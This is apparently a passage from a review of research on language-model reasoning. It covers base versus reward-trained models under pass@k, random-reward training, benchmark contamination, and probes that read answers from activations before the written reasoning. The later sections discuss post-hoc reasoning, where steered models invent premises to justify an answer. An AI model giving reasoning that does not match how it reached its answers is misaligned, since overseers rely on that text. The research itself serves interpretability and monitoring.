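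Park and colleagues' data include a case where no parameters change. Qwen3 8B has a thinking mode that the prompt template switches on or off. The model scored 80.0% on AIME 2024 with thinking on and 30.0% with it off. Its circuit with thinking off contained many heads that were missing from its circuit with thinking on.

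## Comparing the answers of base and reward-trained models

If 13 trained numbers can make a model much better at mathematics, the original model should sometimes solve the same problems without them. Researchers check this by having both models attempt every problem hundreds of times and recording which problems each one solves at least once. The test works on any pair of models and needs only their answers. Its results depend on how many attempts the models get and what counts as a solution, and much of the dispute is about those two choices.

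### One success in k attempts

Researchers average pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, over the problems in a benchmark. If a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, its pass@k on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Experimenters don't know p, so they sample a larger number of answers, n, and count the correct ones, c. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k answers out of n, and C(n − c, k) of these picks contain only wrong answers. This gives the estimate

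pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With four answers, one of them correct, there are six ways to pick two, and three of those pairs don't include the correct answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Putting p = 1/4 into the first formula would give 44%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training then raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to zero.

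| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 51% | 50% |
| 10 | 59% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is the better choice for someone who wants a single answer, although the base model can solve more of the problems given many attempts. A success rate of zero is an idealisation, because a model that fails all 128 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 2.3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

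### Base models overtake trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base and reward-trained versions of Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and of Llama 3.1 8B. The trained versions came from earlier work that rewarded correct answers to school and competition problems, but not format. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, without worked examples, and answered each problem up to 1,024 times.

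The trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem on all six mathematics benchmarks, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Two other trained models started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but eventually fell behind. Programming tasks and mathematics problems with pictures gave similar curves.

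Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one group of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

They then trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

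| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training makes a model sample more efficiently from solutions its base model already reaches, but also makes it lose some of the rarer ones. The results in the table fit this well. However, after step 150, single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems and only 3 on new ones, so the model was probably learning those particular problems, which may have contributed to the loss of rarer solutions. The run was also short compared with the 10,400 steps DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

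The pattern has exceptions. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, all six trained models beat the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256, by one to six problems out of 500. Three also matched or narrowly beat the base model on the new competition problems.

Part of the argument rests on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

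The base model assigned the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems about the same low perplexity as its own most typical solutions. Yue and colleagues infer that the base model could already produce these solutions. But perplexity is averaged over all the tokens in a solution, so it can hide a decisive step that the base model would rarely take. If one token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of one in a million, it raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never write that solution.

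DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, by contrast, stayed well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues attribute this to reasoning patterns it learned from R1. The result agrees with the hybrid experiments, where steering recovered much more of the gap for reward-trained models than for distilled ones.

### Lucky answers

A model given many attempts has many chances to reach a correct answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

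Yue and colleagues knew of this problem and read the solutions to the hardest questions themselves. On 25 GSM8K questions, the base model's success rate was above zero but below 5%, and they found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of them. For AIME, they first removed 12 problems that the model could occasionally answer without reasoning. Of the seven hard problems that remained, one was ambiguous, and the base model had sound solutions to five of the other six.

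One of the two AIME solutions they print as correct shows how difficult this grading is. The problem gives the number of residents who own each of four things, exactly two of them, and exactly three of them, and asks how many own all four. After several false starts, the base model finds the right equation. But it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and works out 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it still gets the correct answer, 73. A grader could pass this solution for its method or fail it for its arithmetic.

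Wen and colleagues argue that base models catch up with reward-trained models mainly through lucky answers. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same estimator as pass@K but counts a response only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. If 10 out of 100 responses have the right answer but only 2 of those have sound reasoning, pass@10 is 67% and CoT-Pass@10 is 19%.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a reward-trained version of it. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. AIME 2025 is the better evidence because it came out after the base model's training data was collected. The trained model showed little advantage on MATH-500 and AMC, where the base model soon found sound solutions too, and no improvement on Minerva. They attribute the Minerva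 result to the training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

One example concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model assumed that the rhombus was a square, then wrongly treated the origin, where the diagonals cross, as a point on the curve. It still got the correct answer, 480.

The grader was an eight-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from a later version of R1. It judged each solution three times, and Wen and colleagues report results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice and all three times. The same model with the same instructions is likely to repeat some of its mistakes, so requiring three passes probably removes fewer errors than it would if the runs erred independently. In that case, a grader that wrongly passed 10% of flawed solutions on each run would pass only 0.1% of them all three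 times. Wen and colleagues checked some verdicts on hard problems by hand, which is reassuring but doesn't measure how often the grader errs on each model's solutions. The instructions also count missing steps as errors, so the grader may fail a terse solution from the base model and pass the same argument when the trained model spells it out.

After 180 steps of Wen and colleagues' own training run, the model was answering almost all of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those correct answers still contained flawed reasoning. The reward could then do little to correct the reasoning, because when all the responses to a question are correct, each has an advantage of zero.

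Lucky guesses can't fully explain why the curves cross. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in programming, where a program that passes a full set of tests is rarely a guess. The base model also did especially well on Minerva, whose free-form answers are harder to guess than AIME's. Other results on programming point the opposite way. According to Wen and colleagues, *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) found that its trained model improved pass@k up to k = 1,024, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems. They also cite *ProRL* (2025), which trained for longer and reported new reasoning patterns, along with some loss in pass@k. The outcome probably depends on how long and how broadly the model trains.

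### Solutions assembled from better steps

A model that can perform every step of a solution may still almost never complete it. If each of five steps succeeds independently 30% of the time, the whole solution succeeds 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24% of the time. Raising each step's success rate to 70% raises the total to 16.8%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that reward training creates abilities by improving steps the model can already do, which lets it solve problems it almost never solved before.

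They tested this with four invented systems of calculation, to prevent the models from recalling answers. In one, each state has three letters, and the model combines two states by adding the letters in matching positions, counting A as 0 and wrapping from Z back to A. For example, ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. They trained the models for 100 steps on problems with a single operation, then tested them on problems with two to five.

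Wang and colleagues count a problem as solvable if a model succeeds in at least 12.5% of attempts. Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable afterward, with an average success rate of about 60%. The success rate on whole problems also correlated with the product of the success rates on their separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some skills got worse, mainly in Llama and Gemma models that had already mastered them.

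Final answers are graded reliably because a program computes the correct ones, and three-letter answers are hard to guess. Nobody graded the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested each step as a separate question, which shows what the model can do but not what it did in a longer solution. Most of the starting models were instruction-tuned. Their rewards began near zero and rose sharply, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to put the answer in the required box.

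This is good evidence that training on easy problems can make harder ones solvable. Whether the ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model that solves a problem 0.24% of the time has a 73% chance of failing all of 128 attempts, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. Wang and colleagues would say the model lacks the ability if it failed all 128 attempts, while Yue and colleagues would say the same model has it if it succeeded once in 1,024. With 20 such steps, the starting rate would be about 3 in 100 billion, and no realistic amount of sampling would find a solution. Training that made such a problem reliably solvable would, for practical purposes, have created an ability, even if every step was familiar.

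### Training with random rewards

If training mainly brings out existing abilities, the reward may not need to carry much information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the check of the final answer with progressively worse reward signals and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
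|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The most common answer among 64 samples from the untrained model | 27.1 points |
| Matching an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Rewarding responses by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The fact that most rewarded responses happened to be right isn't enough to explain this, because the training rule subtracts the group's average reward. If most rewarded responses are right, most penalised ones are too, so the effects of the rewards and penalties should cancel out on average.

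Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with the uninformative rewards, and the OLMo models improved clearly only when the reward tracked correct answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards also had a much clearer advantage on AIME 2025, which came out after the model. The other rewards changed its accuracy on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 solutions contained code, although the model could not run the code and predicted its output instead. These solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to about 95%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

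The model might just use code on easier problems, so the researchers also made every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, which resembles the effect of starting the response with "To" and accounts for up to 15 of the 21 points. The same opening lowered accuracy for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B and all the Llama and OLMo models they tested. Rewarding wrong answers still improved accuracy on MATH-500 when responses with Python earned nothing, so other habits must matter too.

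### Memory, clipping or a strong starting model

Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards strengthened the code habit because of clipping, the part of DeepSeek's rule that limits each update. Once a token in a rewarded response has become 20% more likely than when the model wrote it, the rule stops raising its probability. A token with a probability of 50% can therefore rise to 60%, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. They argue that this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. When they turned clipping off, accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run instead of improving steadily.

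Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got nearly the opposite result in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. When they trained the same model with random rewards, accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the rest of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is less convincing than the experiment, because under random rewards the rest of the update has no preferred direction and partly cancels out over hundreds of steps, while even a small bias from clipping adds up.

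Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit from random rewards. A distilled Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training without clipping became unstable and its accuracy collapsed. QwQ-32B also improved, while the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. Their theory measures how much advantage random rewards take away from correct responses. If a group has G responses and m of them are correct, the expected loss is

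m(G − m) / G

This loss falls as a strong model gets closer to solving every problem, but the formula gives the same loss, 1.75, for 2 correct responses out of 16 as for 14. A further result about the kinds of labelling errors favours strong models. Neither result explains how random rewards could improve a model, since correct responses still receive an average advantage of zero. The theory is better at explaining why random rewards do strong models little harm.

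A simpler possibility is that Qwen's training data contained the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models could write the remaining 40% word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
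| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. Its training data evidently included many problems from older benchmarks, since its accuracy dropped sharply on newer ones. Skill at guessing how mathematics problems end would not explain that drop.

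To test whether contamination explains the gains, Wu and colleagues trained the same model on randomly generated arithmetic expressions. The model improved steadily only when correct answers were rewarded, eventually passing what they treat as the base model's ceiling. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. The experiment removes contamination, but it also replaces varied competition problems with long calculations, where writing Python or recognising a problem type may help less. The results therefore support contamination as an explanation but don't separate its effect from that of the change in problem type.

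*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) uses path patching to look for the recall inside the model. Path patching copies activations between runs, as in the filler-token experiments, but along one connection at a time. The paper argues that random and other uninformative rewards switch Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But an answer can also become right because the model switched to Python or finished in the required format, so selecting questions this way partly assumes the conclusion.

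Chen and colleagues think contamination can't be the only explanation because random rewards also helped models outside the Qwen-Math family. Their distilled Llama is a poor test of this, since they report that both its base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. Better evidence comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint with coin-toss rewards on prompts containing an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, followed by random tokens instead of a problem. After 500 steps, accuracy on held-out questions had risen from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

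The OLMo result shows that random rewards can also produce gains in models other than Qwen, even when the training questions don't prompt recall of memorised material. It doesn't rule out recall on the test questions. The instruction also specified how to write the final answer, so some of the gain may have come from training on that format.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, considers the dispute open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are also compatible. A model may recall a memorised solution more easily once it starts writing in the style in which it first saw it, and either clipping or chance could push it towards that style. Under every explanation, most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH-500 required no information about which answers were right. The results on AIME 2025 and the arithmetic experiment suggest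 that correct rewards teach the model something more. With correct rewards, the model also used more code at first and then gradually less, as its solutions in ordinary language improved.

### Gains from the prompt and the answer format

Qwen's official chat template substantially lowers the accuracy of its base models, which weren't trained on dialogues in that format. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reward training only restored the accuracy the model already had without the template when it always chose the most likely next token. Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could sometimes raise the same model's score before reward training.

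Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, with official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat an ordinary prompt that includes worked examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning, since such prompts are easy to try. Many of the gains reported in this literature are measured from a baseline lower than the scores these prompts achieve.

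Differences in answer format can also make a base model score far below a reward-trained one at k = 1 and catch up at larger k. Suppose two models each work out the right answer half the time, but the base model puts it where the checker can read it in only 40% of its responses, while the trained model always does. The base model then scores 20% at k = 1 and the trained model 50%, but at k = 20 they score about 99% and 100%, although they are equally good at the mathematics. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples and report that these models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical responses, so formatting must explain some of the early gap. It can't explain why a base model would end up ahead.

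The same caution applies to gains on subjects outside the training. A model that has learned to finish its work and state one clear answer will score higher in chemistry as well as algebra, whether or not it reasons better about either.

### What samples leave open

The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero. Given enough attempts, a base model can therefore produce any proof, and so can a program that picks tokens at random, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. The claim that a base model can already solve a problem is meaningful only with a stated number of attempts, and the choice of 128 or 1,024 reflects computing budgets more than any property of the model. A base model's failure is also inconclusive, because a different prompt or a few hundred more attempts may produce a success.

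Larger samples can show how often a model gives an answer, but not how it computes that answer. Two models that assign the same probability to every possible response would have the same pass@k and CoT-Pass@K, even if one recalled its answers and the other worked them out.

Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B only the opening words of a question, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, then wrote a complete, correct chain of reasoning and answered 7. Any grader would have accepted the solution, and its reasoning looked like a derivation. Only the model's ability to complete the question showed that it had seen the problem before.

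## Reading the answer from activations before it is written

Activations can help distinguish a recalled answer from a derived one when the text can't. If a probe can predict the final answer before the model writes its first step, the steps may be post-hoc reasoning, written after the model has selected an answer. This prediction is easy for many simple questions. It is harder to tell whether the model uses the information that the probe reads, and whether its answer could still change.

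### Predicting yes or no before the first step

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small instruction-tuned models, two from Gemma 2 and three from Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each question had two options, and the prompt included four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers randomised which option was A and which was B, so the probe had to predict the answer's meaning, not just its letter.

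The probe reads the residual stream at that last colon, before the model has written anything. On 500 training questions per task, Cox and colleagues averaged the activations that preceded a final "yes" and those that preceded a final "no", then subtracted:

w = mean(yes) − mean(no)

This is the same calculation that produces a steering vector. To predict the answer to a new question, they computed the cosine similarity between the question's activation and w. A high similarity predicts "yes".

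They measured the probe's success by AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose two "yes" cases score 0.6 and 0.4, and two "no" cases score 0.5 and 0.1. Of the four yes-no pairs, only 0.4 and 0.5 are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.75.

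The table gives the range of AUC across the five models and the average change in accuracy when the models wrote out steps instead of answering immediately.

| Task | Example | Change from writing steps | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | A soldier at Iwo Jima speaks into an iPhone | +1.2 points | 0.99–1.00 |
| Social judgements | Is "keeping things clean" appropriate? | −0.2 points | 0.99–1.00 |
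| Sports | Is "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible? | +9.4 points | 0.81–0.96 |
| Logical deduction | Which of three books is leftmost? | +9.7 points | 0.69–0.88 |

The probe predicts the model's own answer, not just the correct one. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of the anachronism questions right with written steps, yet the probe's AUC was 0.988. If "yes" was the correct answer to half the questions, a probe that perfectly detected the correct answer would have scored at most about 0.8. So the activations before the first step already distinguish many of the questions the model will get wrong.

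Cox and colleagues take the lower scores on logical deduction as a sign that the models work out those answers while writing. That is plausible, but the results for individual models don't fit it well. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from written steps on this task, 24 points, but also had the highest AUC, 0.88, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest, 0.69. The smaller model was right only 62% of the time, and answers that are partly guesses are hard to predict no matter when the model decides on them.

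Cox and colleagues also replaced the written reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on sports, where 52% changed. But when they substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, between 52% and 78% of answers changed on the anachronism task, where the probe was almost perfect. An answer that a probe can read at the start may therefore be only provisional, since the model can still change it when the written reasoning supports a different one.

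### Pushing a model towards the other answer

Even if a probe can read the answer from the activations, the model may not use that information, because its final answer could come from a separate calculation that happens to agree. To test this, Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations at every generated token, at the layer where the probe worked best. On questions the model had answered correctly, they steered it towards the wrong answer, raising the steering strength from 2 to 20. As a control, they used a new random vector for each question, with the same length as the probe's direction and perpendicular to it.

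The probe's direction flipped more answers than random vectors for every model and task. Random vectors also flipped a fair number, usually levelling off near 50%, the rate expected if the model could no longer reason and simply guessed. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random vectors affected them less. High strengths often made the responses unreadable, so most runs ended before reaching a strength of 20.

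GPT-5-mini then judged the responses with flipped answers, checking whether the stated premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. Some responses contained a made-up premise, such as one that called Lionel Messi a basketball player and then judged a sentence about him plausible. Others had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow. For example, Gemma 2 2B was told that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand and repeated this, but then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest" as implausible.

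Cox and colleagues use both patterns to defend their interpretation. They argue that inventing a premise to fit the wrong answer takes some ability, so the steering can't simply have broken the model's reasoning, and that a conclusion contradicting correct premises suggests the answer didn't come from the written reasoning. Both arguments are weaker than they first look. In a random sample of 200 judged responses, 47 had invented premises with a conclusion that followed, 40 had true premises with a conclusion that didn't, and 108 had both faults. The judge marked the other five as sound, which must be a mistake because every answer was wrong. More than half the sample was therefore incoherent, although it included responses from very strong steering, which were incoherent more often.

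Another possible, simpler explanation for the non-sequiturs is that continuing to add the vector while the model wrote its final answer directly raised the score of "No". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest no longer adding the vector just before the final answer. Invented premises are better evidence that the vector affects more than the last few tokens, because they appear earlier in the text.

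It is also unclear what the vector represents. Cox and colleagues think it is a general concept, such as "impossible" or "implausible", that determines the answer once the model applies it to a question. They applied the logit lens to the probe directions and found some words that fit this interpretation, but for Gemma 2 2B most of the top tokens were unrelated fragments such as "amsmath" and "Hotspur".

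Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The AUC was above 0.9 for anachronisms and considerably lower for the other tasks. Steering flipped hardly any more answers than random vectors did, even on anachronisms, so there was no sign that the model used the answer that could be read from its activations. They speculate that reward training makes the final answer depend more on the written text. But steering could also have failed because the method doesn't suit GPT-OSS, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward units. Other researchers left it out of their steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique.

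### Deciding to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B, in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They gave each model a request and a list of tools, such as a weather lookup, and the model had to decide whether to call one. A linear probe on the activations just before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases.

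The prediction got worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 100% by the end. The probe's decisions before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time, so the model may have changed its decision in up to one case in five. Some decisions were probably obvious from the prompt, since one benchmark includes requests with no tools and the other pairs simple solvable requests with requests that none of the available tools fit.

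To make a steering vector, Esakkiraja and colleagues subtracted the average activation before "no tool" decisions from the average before "tool" decisions. They added or subtracted this vector while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its response. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped at the greatest steering strength, out of 100 new examples for each direction.

| Model | Benchmark | Stopped calling a tool | Started calling a tool |
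|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3 4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1 9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1 9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The control was a direction that separates true from false statements in a different dataset with similar activation sizes. It flipped no decisions. This direction is a better comparison than a random vector because the model uses it for something else.

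When a user asked Qwen3 4B to "play baby Shark" and its only tool set the volume, the model normally explained that it couldn't play songs. With steering, it wrote that perhaps the user wanted the song, and that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100". GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared steered responses with ordinary ones. On When2Call, they agreed on 58 of the cases in which Qwen3 4B started calling a tool, and attributed 53 of these to invented facts, default values or user wishes.

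Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought often rationalises a decision instead of resisting it. Yet one of their comparisons suggests that the text also helps determine the decision. With thinking turned off, the same vector flipped far fewer of Qwen3 4B's When2Call decisions, 18% against 49% in one direction and 29% against 62% in the other. If the decision were final before the first token, thinking shouldn't have made it so much easier to change. A longer response gives the vector more tokens to act on, and once the model has written a bad reason, that reason is part of the input for everything it writes afterwards.

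### Following the answer through a long chain of thought

A single prediction before the reasoning starts can't show when a model settles on its answer. Boppana and colleagues followed the answer through the whole chain of thought in two reasoning models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways to predict, from the text so far, which of four options the model would choose.

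The first method was a probe on the activations. A linear probe that looked at a single token was right only 32% of the time for R1, little better than chance, because the answer isn't readable at every token. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, averages the activations with those weights and classifies the result. Trained on random opening parts of the reasoning, it was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions. The second method was forced answering. In the third, a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and reported which option the reasoning was leading to, or "N/A" if it couldn't tell.

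On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of a broad test that mostly requires recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, while the text-only reader lagged well behind. On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest subset of the GPQA science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues measured the difference by fitting a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the reasoning. At every 5% of the reasoning's length, they took the difference between the slopes of the probe's curve and the reader's curve. They call the average of these differences the performativity rate. For example, if both accuracies rise in straight lines, the probe's from 85% to 95% and the reader's from 45% to 95%, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.50 per full chain of thought, so the rate is 0.40.

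| Model and test | Probe compared with reader | Forced answering compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

As the example shows, when the two curves meet at the end, the rate is roughly the size of the gap at the beginning. A rate near zero means only that the curves rise in parallel. The rate would be zero even if the probe led by 40 points from the first step to the last, although much of what the probe could read would be missing from the text. The curves for R1 on GPQA start close together, so this isn't a serious problem there.

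The reader was told to return "N/A" instead of guessing too early, while forced answering always produces a letter, and this adds to the gap. But the same reader gave a rate of almost zero for R1 on GPQA, so its caution can't explain why MMLU and GPQA differ. R1 apparently has many MMLU answers before it starts reasoning, but has to reach many GPQA answers by reasoning. The difference between the tests is much less sharp for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA is about half its rate on MMLU.

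Probes can read the answer earlier in larger models. Averaged over all positions in MMLU reasoning, the best probe was right 55% of the time for the distilled 1.5B R1 model, 73% for the distilled 32B model and 88% for the full R1. The gap between the probe and the text-only reader was also smaller in the small models, particularly in the first half of the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues infer that small models have to work out answers that large ones can recall. Some of the trend may come from the probes, which failed to learn at most layers of the distilled 14B model, possibly because training was unstable. The full R1 also differs from its distilled versions in more than size.

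Forced answering has a weakness too. In the distilled 14B and 32B models, its accuracy fell in the second half of the reasoning while the probe's didn't. Boppana and colleagues suggest that an interrupted model may give whichever answer its current step makes plausible. A wrong forced answer therefore doesn't prove that the model lacked the right one.

### Whether the probe works out the answer itself

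A model's activations as it reads a question contain the question, so a powerful enough classifier could solve the problem from them and predict the answer, even if the model had not started to solve it. For example, someone who sees 17 and 24 in the activations can predict that their product is even, whether or not the model has started to multiply.

Boppana and colleagues tried to rule this out by training the same kind of probe on random labels, and it predicted R1's answers no better than chance. But random labels contain no information about how to answer new questions, so any probe trained on them would fail, no matter how much computation it could do.

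Other results in the paper are more convincing. The probes for R1 improved sharply at about layer 20 and worked from there to layer 60. If the probes were solving the questions themselves, they should also have worked on earlier layers, which contain the question too. A small classifier is also unlikely to hold the knowledge of history, law and medicine that MMLU covers. The probe trained on MMLU was right 68% of the time on R1's GPQA reasoning with no further training, though that average includes late positions where the answer may already be in the text. The argument from layers is weaker for GPT-OSS, because probes had some success on even its first few layers.

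Forced answering supports the same conclusion without a trained classifier, because the model itself produces the answer. It has a similar problem, though, since the model can still compute while it reads the instruction to answer and may finish the work only then. This matters little for MMLU, because a model that can answer immediately doesn't need the steps to find the answer.

### Second thoughts and confidence

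R1's "wait" and "aha" moments could be signs of real doubt or phrases that training happened to reward. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to mark three kinds of inflection in R1's MMLU reasoning: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They called a chain of thought confident if the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. Of the 522 chains, 215 met this criterion.

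R1's confident chains had 2.0 inflections per 100 steps, and its other chains had 4.5. GPT-OSS showed a similar ratio, with 5.3 and 9.6. The paper's abstract says inflections appear "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief, which is too strong. R1's overall rate was 3.8 per 100 steps, which implies that about 15% of its inflections were in confident chains, which by definition had no large shift. Some of the other chains had no large shift either, because their confidence stayed low throughout.

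The link is probably real, but the difficulty of the questions may explain it. A hard question makes a model uncertain and also gives it more to reconsider, so uncertainty and reconsideration would be correlated even if writing "wait" had no effect when it appeared.

To test the timing, Boppana and colleagues looked for inflections within ten steps of a probe shift, which they defined as a change of at least 20% in the leading answer's probability from one step to the next. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a shift as at other times. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 59% after a shift and 35% at other times. On GPQA, the pattern disappeared for R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS. In some comparisons the inflection came before the shift, and changing the window length or threshold changed the results substantially. Inflections are therefore more common in uncertain responses, but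 there is no reliable evidence that a given "wait" marks a specific change of mind.

### Stopping early, and what the remaining text was for

If a probe can read the answer early, stopping the model there saves the remaining tokens. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe's confidence passed a threshold, and took the probe's prediction as the answer.

| Test | Confidence threshold | Tokens saved | Accuracy kept |
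|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 95% | 68% | 97% of the original |
| GPQA-Diamond | 80% | 50% | 97% of the original |

The abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, presumably with other thresholds. Thresholds are meaningful for R1 because the probe is well calibrated, so when its confidence is 90%, it is right about 90% of the time. The probe was overconfident for GPT-OSS on GPQA.

R1's performativity rate on GPQA was close to zero, which Boppana and colleagues read as genuine reasoning, yet half of the text could be cut with little loss of accuracy. Evidently, the second half of a chain of thought can add little even when the first half is needed.

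Other probes predict whether an answer is correct, but not which answer it is. Cox and colleagues describe work by Anqi Zhang and colleagues (2025), who trained a small two-layer network to judge a model's intermediate answers as it reasoned, and also used it to stop the reasoning early. When a model is certain of a wrong answer, only a correctness probe might catch the error.

Text written after a probe can read the answer might still serve as a check, which is useful even if it rarely changes the answer. If the leading answer is right 95% of the time, further work will look pointless in 19 cases out of 20, but nobody can tell beforehand which case is the exception. Stopping early keeps 97% of the accuracy, so if R1 originally got 90 questions out of 100 right, it would now get about 87. Some of that loss is probably the probe's own error, and the rest comes from questions on which the later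 text helped.

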